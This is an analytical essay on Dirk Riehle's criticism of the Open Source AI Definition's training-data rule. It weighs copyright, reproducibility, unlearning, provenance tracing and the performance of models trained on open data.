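# Dirk Riehle's objection to the Open Source AI Definition's treatment of training data

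## What the Open Source AI Definition asks for and why it does not require all the data

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets criteria for deciding whether an artificial intelligence system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation founded in 1998, released version 1.0 at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 28 October 2024 (Open Source Initiative, 2024). The definition's most disputed provision concerns training data, the text, images or other examples from which a model learns. A developer who wants the label must describe this data in detail but need not share all of it. Dirk Riehle, professor of open source software at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nürnberg, objected to this provision in 2024, and others have objected too.

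### Source code, and what might correspond to it in a model

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and edit. A compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Someone who has only the translated version can run the program but will struggle to see how it works, let alone change it. The free software movement therefore asked for four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The OSAID applies these freedoms to AI systems.

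Software is hard to study and modify without its source code. The OSI's older criteria for software, the Open Source Definition (OSD), therefore require the developer to supply the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", as quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Deliberately scrambled code does not meet this requirement.

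A machine learning model has no such text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers, which nobody writes by hand. Training code sets them to more or less random values, runs examples from the training data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the developer keeps the final weights, and the model runs without the training data.

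In ordinary software, the source is the text that programmers edit and that the compiler uses to build the program. For a model, these can be different things. The weights result from data and code, roughly as a compiled program results from its source, so the data seems to be the source. But someone who wants to change a finished model often fine-tunes it, which means training the existing weights a little further on new examples, and this is a reason to treat the weights as source instead. The Open Source Initiative recalls that nobody had a clear answer when it took up the question. It rejects the analogy between training data and source code, arguing that humans program the Linux kernel, whereas a model picks up its abilities in training, often unpredictably, and even its makers have trouble repeating the process.

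### What a developer has to release

In version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, the Open Source Initiative specifies that data information, code and parameters together make up the preferred form for modifying a machine learning system.

Code means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the scripts that processed and filtered the data and the settings of the training run. Parameters means the weights and any other configuration values. The code must come under an OSI-approved licence and the parameters under OSI-approved "terms", a looser word that the OSI chose because it is not legally settled whether weights can be copyrighted. The OSD never mentioned the OSI, but under the Open Source AI Definition, as the lawyer Kyle Mitchell noticed in *Open Source When We Say So*, a complete release under a new licence that let everyone do anything would fail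 until the OSI approved the licence.

The same requirements apply to weights released on their own. If a company publishes its weights but withholds the rest, its model is open-weight, and the OSI does not accept it as open source AI.

Data information begins with a test. The developer must give enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". "Skilled person" is a lawyers' term, which the OSI explains as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for a given duty. It does not explain "substantially equivalent". There is no benchmark and no margin of error, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a rebuilt model that does somewhat worse still qualifies. One illustration, in the Open Source Initiative's *How we passed the AI conundrums*, suggests a generous reading. A developer has made a system that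 recognises bone cancer and cannot release the patients' data. Others take the code, the description and an anonymised sample, and train on their own X-rays. They get a slightly different system, and the OSI is content with that. (The definition itself does not require the anonymised sample.)

Three clauses then set out what the information must include:

1. A complete description of all the training data, covering where it came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how they labelled, processed and filtered it. This extends to "unshareable" data, which the developer may not lawfully pass on.
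2. A list of all the publicly available training data, with the places to get it.
3. A similar list of the data that third parties can supply, including for a fee. Someone rebuilding the model may therefore have to pay. The OSI compares this to open hardware, where a builder may have to buy a component.

In its FAQ the OSI sorts training data into four classes and attaches a duty to each.

| Class | Meaning | What the developer owes |
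|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, change and reshare it | The data itself |
| Public | Others can inspect it while it stays available | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps by paying | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer has an explainable reason not to share it, such as personal information | A description detailed enough for, say, a hospital to build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients |

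The definition does not include the duty in the first row. Its three clauses require a description and two lists, but not the release of a dataset. Suppose a company wrote its own training examples, owns them outright and has never published them. The FAQ requires the company to share them, although the clauses require only that it describe them. In *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments*, which announced the first release candidate, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) admitted that it had failed to make clear that "if you can share the data you must", and it promised to look for better wording. Version 1.0 contains no such sentence. How strict the OSAID is therefore depends a good deal on whether one follows its text or the OSI's commentary.

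### How the wording changed

Earlier drafts required less. In draft 0.0.8, the Open Source Initiative required enough information to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". It listed the details (provenance, selection, labelling and so on) only as examples, and its checklist classed the training datasets as optional components whose release would be "appreciated".

That ranking comes from a vote in February 2024. About thirty volunteers, in four groups that each studied one system, voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. Training code, model architecture and parameters came out as "required" and training datasets as "maybe required". In its final report on the process, the Open Source Initiative concedes that it drew the line between "maybe" and "likely" required arbitrarily. It wanted to see whether a definition without mandatory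 datasets would let in models such as Meta's Llama, which it regarded as clearly not open source. Critics called voting the wrong method and the choice of volunteers biased. A vote by about thirty people is also weak evidence of what practitioners need, and the OSI relies on it when defending the result.

Draft 0.0.9, released in August 2024, kept the phrase about similar data, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recorded. The Open Source Initiative's *Community input drives the new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* described training data as "a benefit, not a requirement". The requirements became stricter that autumn, when the first release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* dropped "same or similar data" and introduced the three clauses, which list what the developer now "must" include. In the second candidate, the Open Source Initiative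 changed "a detailed description" of the data to "the complete description", and version 1.0 kept that wording.

The dropped phrase matters less than it might seem, because anyone who rebuilds a model trained on data that can't be shared still has to use similar data. Ayah Bdeir, Mozilla's head of AI strategy, still quoted the old wording in the OSI's press release on the day version 1.0 came out.

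### Why the OSI did not require all the data

The most carefully argued reason for not requiring all the data concerns copyright. Felix Reda is a former member of the European Parliament who directs developer policy at the code-hosting company GitHub. In *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*, Reda argues that open source software rests on the assumption that whoever releases a program has the right to pass on everything in it, and that this assumption fails for AI. The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that let developers copy protected works to train AI on them, but the EU exceptions do not cover putting those works online for others.

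Reda gives the example of a text on a public website whose owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of machine training. A developer may lawfully train on the text but not republish it. The developer can, however, publish a recipe that states which version of the text they used, when, how and from which site they retrieved it, and how they split it into the units a model processes. A second developer can then lawfully make a fresh copy under the same copyright exception and follow the recipe to train an equivalent model. If the OSAID required the dataset itself, this model could not be open source, and the exceptions would benefit only proprietary developers.

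Using only public domain works does not solve the problem, because the public domain differs between countries. The first version of Mickey Mouse is free to use in the United States but still under copyright in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Copying a work has to comply only with the law of the country where the copying happens, whereas publishing it online has to comply with the law of every country where people can access it.

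This argument against compulsory publication seems to me hard to answer, but it is a weaker argument for accepting a description of the data instead. Reda's example is a text under version control that is still online, so a description is enough to find exactly the same words. Reda adds that a description suffices only if a skilled person can rebuild the system from it. The OSI concedes that public data decays as links die. Once the owner has taken the page down, the second developer can no longer use the description to get the data.

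A dataset's legal status can also change after a model is released. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, a text collection on which the research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models. The Pile was taken down after an allegation of copyright infringement in the United States, yet sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. Under a rule requiring all the data, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan, whether it stopped being open source on the day of the takedown, and what would happen to applications built on it. Such a rule could deal with the takedown by judging a model as of its release date, but the difference between countries would remain. The OSI also suspects that proprietary developers trained on much the same questionable material, which is harder to prove because outsiders can't see their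 data. If so, a duty to publish would mostly burden developers who are candid about their sources.

Other data should not be published. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a diagnostic system on their records without agreeing to have those records published online. Much Indigenous knowledge is under protections that do not fit open licences. Federated learning trains a model where the data is already stored, so nobody assembles a dataset that could be released.

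The Open Source Initiative's broadest conclusion is that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a niche. It says that freely shareable data is "a tiny fraction of what is necessary to train powerful systems", though it gives no figure, and that whole fields such as medicine would be excluded. Its later *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) weakens this claim a little. The report welcomes the growth of open datasets and names the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI as trained entirely on such data. Language models can evidently be built under a stricter rule, but that does not solve the problem for medicine.

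The OSI also argues from precedent that open source has always allowed closed dependencies. The text editor Emacs is open source even when it runs on Apple's macOS, where it depends on a proprietary compiler and system libraries. The OSI adds that anyone who wants stricter requirements can set them, as the Debian project does when it adds its own conditions to the OSD. The comparison is loose, because a Mac user who cannot read Apple's libraries can still read every line of Emacs, whereas unshareable training data shaped the weights themselves. On this point, the OSI relies on a further claim that people can modify a finished model without its original data because the weights have already absorbed what was in it.

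The Open Source Initiative also denies that reproducibility was ever the aim of open source. Yet when it defended draft 0.0.8, it wrote that users should have everything they need to recreate a system "from scratch". The two statements are compatible only if recreating a system means making one that behaves much the same but has different weights.

### Which models pass, and where the definition stands now

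Volunteers tried the drafts out on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024. The Open Source Initiative reports these results:

- **Pass:** Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (both LLM360), T5 (Google).
- **Would probably pass with different legal terms:** BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII).
- **Fail:** Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral).

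These verdicts are rough, and the OSI does not treat them as certifications. Reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, before the tightening. Most could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed, and LLM360 assessed itself. Falcon had earlier been on the list of failures for not sharing data information. The OSI's board had insisted on having positive examples, and the working question was whether a definition without compulsory datasets would include Pythia while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama, so the exercise was not a blind test of the rule. The definition did sort those models as hoped, and OLMo passed as well. But the developers of both Pythia and OLMo had published their training data, so the models' success is little evidence of whether a description alone is enough.

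After the release, the OSI planned to have a committee suggest changes to the text every quarter. No new version has followed, but the OSI now presents the rule differently. In its 2025 conference report, it lists "the complete training data" as the requirement, with detailed information as the substitute where the data cannot be distributed. This matches the FAQ's interpretation, which is stricter than the three clauses.

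The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to give their views on the future of the OSAID at small meetings in Raleigh and Barcelona in October 2026. Participants may not attribute remarks to one another. The definition on the OSI's website was still version 1.0 when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared on 1 December.

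## Riehle's argument about training data

Dirk Riehle led the open source research group of the software company SAP in Silicon Valley before he became a professor in Erlangen, according to his OOP Konferenz speaker biography. He also edits the open source column in *Computer*, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, and has written several of its articles.

The 2024 text in which Riehle objected to the OSAID's treatment of training data has not been found, so its wording and exact premises are unknown. His thinking is easier to follow in what he published before and after it, especially a December 2023 magazine article on the definition of open source software and a February 2026 blog post on AI. The blog post is the only piece he has filed under his blog's "Open Source AI" tag.

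### What he expects of a definition

In *The Future of the Open Source Definition*, Riehle (2023) reduces the free software definition and the OSD to one sentence: software is open source if its licence gives everyone the right to use it, to modify it, and to pass it on, modified or not, for free. The sentence does not mention source code. Riehle treats access to it as a consequence of being able to change a program "to one's liking". In August 2024, the month the OSI released draft 0.0.9 of the OSAID, he gave nearly the same definition in a column, *Free and open-source software* (Riehle, 2024), again starting from the rights to use, modify and pass on software.

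On this account, developers owe people the source code only because nobody can properly use the right to modify without it. By the same reasoning, a developer need not release the training data if people can modify the model to their liking using its weights and code. If they can't, a description of the data is enough only when it lets them obtain the data or something that serves as well. The OSI could accept all of this and still defend its rule, because it believes that people can modify a finished model without the original data. The disagreement is then about how much "to one's liking" covers. Removing the influence of one group of documents, for example, is a much larger change than adjusting a model's tone. Riehle's 2023 article does not settle the point because it does not discuss AI.

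Riehle values the OSD as "a practical and sharp tool for making decisions". When someone proposes a new licence, people on the OSI's mailing lists compare it with the definition's ten criteria, and many organisations have failed to get their own licences approved. The OSAID's data rule is less sharp because it leaves "substantially equivalent" undefined. A reviewer can check whether a dataset is available for download much more easily than whether a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system without it. Riehle does not make this comparison himself, but it follows from his reasons for admiring the OSD.

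Riehle has also criticised the OSD for covering only licences. The OSI praises peer review and a transparent process in its mission statement, but, as he complains in an undated blog post, *The Missed Opportunity in Defining Open Source #OpenCoreSummit*, a company can develop its software in private and still meet the definition. Riehle thinks most commercial open source violates the collaborative process that the OSI had in mind. By leaving that process out, he argues, the OSI "opened the door" to vendors who now want to change the definition so that they can use more restrictive licences and still benefit from the good name of open source. He ends by wondering whether it is too late to fix this.

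In the 2023 article, Riehle has little hope that the OSI will add open governance to the definition. Enthusiasts have asked for this, but he reports that their calls "have led nowhere". Vendors oppose the idea, and companies pay for most open source development. He also doubts that anyone could easily define open governance in terms that a reviewer could apply. Meanwhile, vendors want the OSI to accept "source-available" licences, which let people see and change the code but forbid them to compete with the vendor. Riehle is "very happy" that the OSI refuses.

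Unlike both of these campaigns, a demand for training data concerns what the developer hands over, which the OSD already covers for software. To adopt a strict data rule, the OSI would therefore only have to treat the data as part of a model's source. It would not have to take on governance, the change that Riehle considers out of reach.

### His view of commercial firms

Riehle's other writing suggests that his objection to incomplete AI releases does not come from hostility to the companies behind them. Around the end of 2024, he posted a short explanation of the word "openwashing" on his *Latest Publications on Industry and Research* page. He writes that supporters of community open source use the word to shame commercial open source companies into changing their business model and to keep others from adopting it.

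Riehle has defended that business model. Companies that use it typically give their product away under an open source licence to win users, and sell a separate commercial licence. Once the product has matured, they may drop the open source licence. In one post, Riehle proposed celebrating this change, which many developers see as a betrayal, arguing that these companies discover useful open source software that is otherwise hard to find. In the 2023 article, he adds that users could have seen the change coming, because a vendor that collects the rights to every contribution is plainly preparing to earn money from them.

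Riehle accepts that companies run their projects as they like, as long as they don't call something open source when it doesn't meet the definition. When the start-up GitButler called its software open source in early 2024 even though the licence restricted competition, he expected the attempt to fail as earlier ones had. He judges AI companies in much the same way in 2026.

### Open models and open source AI

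In *Europe's AI opportunity*, Riehle (2026) responds to an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that Chinese companies were embracing open source AI with their government's backing. He replies that these companies typically provide "only open models", by which he means roughly open-weight models. He thinks true open source AI requires "all components that allow anyone to fully read, modify, run, and distribute the work".

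He does not list these components or mention the OSI or its definition, so whether he counts the training data among them has to be inferred. The best evidence comes later in the post, where he says that a group of companies building an open source AI could use only open data. Under the OSAID, the group could also train on hospital records that it is not allowed to share, describe them in detail, and still qualify. His conclusion makes sense if the data has to be released with the model.

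Riehle contrasts the group with companies such as Google and Anthropic, which he says buy people's "facial, identity, and health data", and he may instead mean only that a respectable joint project could not do that. But he then proposes letting individual companies add proprietary extensions to the shared model, "reprehensible or not", to make up for the disadvantage. If the same companies may do separately what they can't do together, the obstacle is probably the openness of the joint project. He therefore more likely has a strict data rule in mind, though he never says so explicitly.

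His main argument against open models in this post is commercial. Open source software, he writes, is a "strategic weapon" for companies that know how to use it:

- A free alternative limits what the market leader can charge.
- Lower costs let a company offer lower prices and so reach more customers.
- A new ecosystem grows around the software and enlarges the company's market.

Riehle thinks a company can't repeat this success with open models, because they won't produce the commercial community needed to carry the work forward. He does not explain why. Presumably he means that companies that share source code can improve a common product, whereas those that receive only finished weights depend on the original developer for the next version. Each can fine-tune its own copy, but none can take over development from the beginning.

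If that is the reasoning, it covers only part of his list. A company can run a model cheaply without being able to rebuild it, and that is enough to put pressure on the market leader's prices. Riehle observes that many people are "only too eager" to use inexpensive Chinese models, and he expects the savings to overcome their mistrust. The argument is stronger for the ecosystem, where businesses must decide whether to build on something they can't maintain.

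A further difficulty comes from the 2023 article, where Riehle writes that vendors who own their open source products usually receive few outside contributions and develop most of the code themselves. These products have still won their vendors many customers, so the lack of outside developers does not by itself show that an open model must fail. The vendor's customers can, however, continue from the last open version if the vendor changes course. After the database company Redis gave up its open source licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation announced within eight days that it would host such a continuation, as Riehle noted at the time. With an open model, outsiders could continue from the last weights, but they could not repeat the training that produced them.

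### A consortium that uses only open data

Riehle's remedy is for European companies to jointly build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular uses. He sees little chance of any one of these companies catching up with American and Chinese competitors soon. He has long been interested in what he calls user-led consortia, in which companies that need some piece of software develop it jointly, or pay for its development, and release it as open source. Around spring 2025, he urged German industry to make more use of them to reduce its dependence on Silicon Valley. But their projects mostly serve a single industry, and a foundation model costs far more, as Riehle acknowledges when he describes the field as an arms race with high capital requirements.

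The members might not make money from the models directly. Riehle cites Intel as a precedent, because it supported the free operating system Linux against Microsoft's Windows. A processor maker gains when the operating system costs less, because customers have more left to spend on hardware. Riehle similarly expects free European models to "take the air out of" American and Chinese profits and shift revenue to related products, where the members could earn it.

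Riehle accepts that using only open data would put the consortium at a disadvantage from the start, although he does not estimate how large. The OSI had much the same worry and made an exception for data that developers can't share. Riehle would instead keep the shared model fully open and let companies add private data later in their own products, which need not be open source.

This is why he insists on a permissive licence, which lets people build closed products on a work. The alternative, a copyleft licence, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to do so under the same terms. Riehle had earlier described how fewer conditions on software allow more uses and so increase a program's reach. A permissive licence would also give the consortium's members a way to compete with companies that train on data the consortium can't use.

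The OSI's example of a system that recognises bone cancer illustrates the difference. Under the OSAID, its developer can release an open source system without releasing the patients' X-rays. Under Riehle's plan, the developer could take the consortium's general model, train it further on the X-rays, and sell the result. The patients' privacy is safe in both cases, but the permissive licence would not require the developer to publish anything. The plan could therefore leave the public with a completely open general model and closed medical ones, a drawback Riehle does not discuss. The OSAID at least gives medical developers a reason to release most of what they have.

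The two sides hardly differ on models trained entirely on open data. The Open Source Initiative's stricter reading of its own definition would also require the consortium to publish its data. The dispute is about models trained on data that their developers can't pass on.

Riehle also answers the complaint that European companies would be working for the rest of the world. He argues that the consortium's staff would tend to stay in the region but move between employers, spreading their skills better than any training programme. This would benefit Europe, though it would not stop American or Chinese companies from using the permissively licensed model and adding their own private data. He wants no EU money for the project because he expects subsidies to attract people who are after the money and achieve nothing.

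### Testing a model against Wikipedia

In the 2026 post, Riehle also argues that training data, and the way developers process it, shape a model's view of the world, whether or not the model is open. He recalls automatic soap dispensers that responded to white hands but not to black ones, and asks whether a Western patient would get good advice from a health AI trained mostly on data suited to people of Chinese descent. He fears that governments and powerful owners will have their political views built into models. He calls the danger "cultural colonialism", and his examples include Chinese models that lack information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or respond as if they did.

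Riehle proposes a test suite instead of requiring that outsiders be able to inspect the training data. The EU could require that AI systems used in products do not promote a superpower's political values or harm citizens through an unsuitable picture of the world. To check this, Riehle would compare a model's answers with Wikipedia, whose editors argue over disputed points until they settle them. If the answers contradict what the editors have settled on, he thinks "we can safely assume" that someone has tampered with the model for ulterior motives.

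Such a test needs only questions and answers. An examiner could run it on a model whose developer has published nothing, which suits Riehle's purpose because the rule would have to cover closed products too. But it also means he thinks an important part of studying a model can be done without its training data. He does not present this as a concession, and it does not contradict his demand for complete components, because people may want to modify or rebuild a model as well as examine it. It does weaken any claim that outsiders need the data to learn anything worthwhile about a model's values.

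They would learn less from the test than Riehle suggests, however. A soap dispenser may fail on black hands because its makers used too narrow a set of examples, without meaning any harm. Likewise, a language model could depart from Wikipedia because someone interfered with it or because its developers collected mostly texts from one country, and the answers might look the same in both cases. Riehle's Tiananmen example has a similar problem, since he says that developers have found it hard to remove all trace of the massacre from the training data. If a model answers that it has no information about the massacre, it may therefore still have been trained on accounts of it and later trained to avoid the subject. An examiner who had the data could at least check whether it included such accounts and whether the developers had filtered any out.

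## Whether a model can be studied, modified and rebuilt without its training data

People who want developers to release training data often compare training with compilation. They argue that a developer who publishes only the weights has published something like a compiled program. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute over this comparison as unresolved. One of its authors works for the OSI.

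The comparison describes how a model is made better than it describes how people change one, since fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples. Rebuilding a model takes much more. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) lists the training code, data, settings, random numbers drawn during training, supporting software and hardware, and argues that nobody can reconstruct a model from only some of these.

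But the high cost of training a model is a poor reason to reject the comparison with compiling a program. If a program took a month and a warehouse of machines to compile, people would still need its source code to see how it worked.

### Studying a model

Anyone who has the weights can question a model as much as they like, examine its internals, and fine-tune it to see how its behaviour changes. Riehle's proposed comparison with Wikipedia requires even less access. Learning why the model behaves as it does is much harder this way. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that without the training data and the methods used in later training, researchers can only observe outputs and cannot verify a developer's safety claims. That is a little too strong, because researchers can disprove a safety claim by getting the model to misbehave.

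In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) concedes that training data is important for studying machine learning systems. It denies only that people necessarily use the data to modify them. When a developer can't share the data, the OSI expects a detailed description of it to help users understand the system's biases.

Sometimes a description of the training data would be enough to study a model. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares how well text in two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe, can be extracted from two closed models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspected that the differences they found came from the training data, since international broadcasters such as the BBC use Hausa, while Fongbe has hardly any presence online. They couldn't test this because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of each language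 its data contains. Knowing each language's share would have helped a lot, and the description of the data's scope and characteristics that the OSAID requires ought to include those figures.

Benchmark contamination is harder to detect from a description of the training data than from the data itself. If the training data included a test's questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) discusses a result of this kind from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good answers. In some experiments on open-weight models, rewards unrelated to correctness worked as well as proper ones, which can happen when the undisclosed data contains the test. The team works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released all the data for its Olmo 3 models, so they could compare their reinforcement learning questions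 with everything the model had seen earlier and remove the overlap. Someone who knew only that the data came from certain mathematics websites would have to download those sites again and hope that they hadn't changed, and if the developer kept the data private, nobody outside could search it at all.

Tracing a phrase to a possible source also requires the text of the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe an Ai2 system that finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The system's index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows, so it can look up a passage much like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. For one model it searches 3.2 billion documents, or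 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). On 98 test conversations this took about 4.5 seconds on average.

In one example, the model solved a mathematics competition problem, and OLMoTrace found a step of the calculation word for word in data from a late stage of training. The model may have remembered the step, but the match doesn't prove it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any match as a cause. The documents also vary in relevance, and in an early version of the system a human judge gave the top-ranked document an average of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks the exact matches into short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how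 highly each ranked the true source.

OLMoTrace can work for any model whose operator has the full training data, so a developer could offer such searches without publishing the data. A company could let outsiders check whether copyrighted training texts contain a benchmark's questions. Outsiders would have to trust the company's answer, but they would learn more than from a description of the data. The OSAID doesn't require developers to offer any such searches.

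### Modifying a model

The OSI argues that practitioners don't necessarily use the training data when they modify a finished model, and this is right for many changes. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. After training a language model on 7.1 trillion tokens, they wanted it to follow instructions more closely. Further training achieved this but made the model worse at mathematics and reasoning. They then went back to the earlier version and trained it with two teachers, using the further-trained model for instructions and a frozen copy of the earlier version for everything else. This preserved most of the improvement without the damage, and they didn't have to repeat the original training.

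But the OSI's own account of modification goes beyond fine-tuning and includes changes that start from the training data. Its FAQ lists "all legally shareable data used in the training process" among the things people need to fix a faulty AI system. The OSI also gives the example of a developer who removes the non-public data from a training set and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose a games studio is creating a character who is a doctor in 1700, and wants the underlying model to contain no knowledge of bacteria. The studio could do this in three ways.

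| Method | What the studio needs | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The model's answers | A check on every answer | All the knowledge, hidden from players |
| Fine-tuning or unlearning | The weights, texts about bacteria, and other texts to protect general ability | Often hours or days on a few processors | Much of the knowledge, suppressed |
| Filtering the data and retraining | The data, the training code and far more computing power | Thousands to millions of dollars | Little knowledge of bacteria beyond what a player supplies |

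The filter may well be enough for a game. The game's doctor might still recommend boiling the instruments, but that would harm nobody. If the studio publishes the weights, however, anyone can run the model without the filter.

Unlearning changes a model's weights, for example to scramble its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of this kind with filtering the training data, as ways to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers first removed documents about the subject, using a list of terms and in some cases a small model that checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the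 documents, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

Both approaches suppressed the knowledge and had little effect on general ability. When the researchers trained the models further, unlearning soon wore off, even if the new text was unrelated Wikipedia articles. Filtering held up much better, even after 10,000 steps of training on texts about the subject itself. But the filtered models could still use information given to them in a prompt, so the studio's doctor would presumably understand a player who explained what bacteria are. Unlearning was better at preventing this.

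If the change has to survive further training, the studio has good reason to want the original training data. It needs a training set, but not necessarily that one. It could filter another open collection and train on that, but the resulting model would have different strengths in everything else. The original data would let it keep nearly everything else the same. O'Brien and colleagues could trace the differences between their models to the missing documents because they had kept nearly everything else the same.

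When data can't be shared, people who can't see it can't remove one subject from it. They can only leave out the whole dataset. In the OSI's bone cancer example, where the system learned from patients' X-rays, that would leave nothing to train on. It isn't known how many people want such deep changes. Most people who adapt models probably never do, but the OSI's main evidence on what practitioners need is still the vote by about thirty volunteers.

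### Rebuilding a model

The OSI compares its data rule with the treatment of reproducible builds in software. Some projects, including the Linux distribution Debian, try to ensure that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. People can then check that a published program comes from its published source. The OSD doesn't require reproducible builds, and the OSI says that its data rule likewise enables reproducibility without requiring it.

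The analogy with reproducible builds fails when a developer withholds some of a model's training data. A volunteer can make an old program's build reproducible years later because the source code is available, but cannot do the same for a model without the private data. As Hatta notes, a substantially equivalent dataset will not produce identical weights.

Retraining a model, even on its original data, may not produce identical weights. Training usually starts from random values and uses the examples in a random order. A developer can record these choices, but computers also round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over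 many rounds of training. Hatta cites researchers who nevertheless reproduced seven deep learning models exactly by recording and replaying such choices. With different hardware or software versions, the results generally aren't identical.

"Substantially equivalent" is therefore a sensible standard, but someone has to decide how to measure it. An average benchmark score is not enough, because models with nearly equal averages can differ widely on particular tasks. In tests that Liu and colleagues ran for the Instella report, their base model averaged 76.7 and a rival called Moonlight averaged 76.2. On one programming test, Instella scored 65.7 and Moonlight 52.1. On a set of tasks with long documents, Instella scored 41.5 and Moonlight 12.0, because Moonlight's results collapsed somewhere beyond 8,000 tokens.

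Hatta proposes that when exact reproduction is infeasible, developers should specify how much numerical deviation they allow and which statistical test to use to check it. Developers could choose the margin by training the original model several times with different random numbers and measuring how much each ability varies. A rebuilt model would pass if its abilities stayed within that range. This would take several times the computation of a single training run, so it is realistic only for small models.

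One could test the OSAID's rule by giving a skilled team only the description of a dataset and comparing its model with the original. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, then trained otherwise identical small models on a cleaned version of it and on other datasets. Their data gave the best results on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge, but significantly worse results than ordinary web text on tests of everyday common sense, possibly because openly licensed sources include few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. These datasets differ from each other more than a careful replacement would differ from the original, but the result shows that changing sources can alter some abilities and not others. A description has to be detailed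 enough for a team rebuilding the model to avoid such changes.

Cost also limits who can rebuild a model, however good the description. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 processors for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, would cost $719,000. But they also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on publicly accessible data, using consumer graphics cards, for about $6,900 in computing time. Its performance comes close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many university departments could afford $6,900, so released data is useful in practice to more people than the price of Olmo 3 suggests.

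### What models trained on open data achieve

Whether a model's training data counts as open depends on how strictly one defines open data. Anyone can download Olmo's training data, but the people who wrote the texts may not all have agreed to their reuse. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licence on such a collection does not cover the individual documents. The Open Source Initiative acknowledged in 2024 that Dolma, the dataset used to train the first Olmo models, appeared to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile.

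Kandpal and colleagues trained their two Comma models, each with 7 billion parameters, only on text that anyone may reuse. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of similar size and training budget, such as Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. But those models were already old, and Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. The researchers trained the second Comma model on twice as many tokens as the first by repeating the same mixture, which meant using some sources up to 16 times. This repetition lends some support to the OSI's worry that freely shareable text is scarce, although the researchers think a better mixture would have helped.

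Developers who release their data without insisting on open licences for every document have come much closer to matching the performance of competing open-weight models. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 with other models, including K2-V2 from the LLM360 project and the Swiss model that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) present in *Apertus*. Selected scores from that comparison are below.

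| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B (open data) | K2-V2 70B (open data) | Apertus 70B (open data) | Qwen 3 32B (open-weight) | Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 96.2 | 94.5 | 36.2 | 95.4 | 87.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 39.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 57.7 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 74.6 |
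| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 45.0 |

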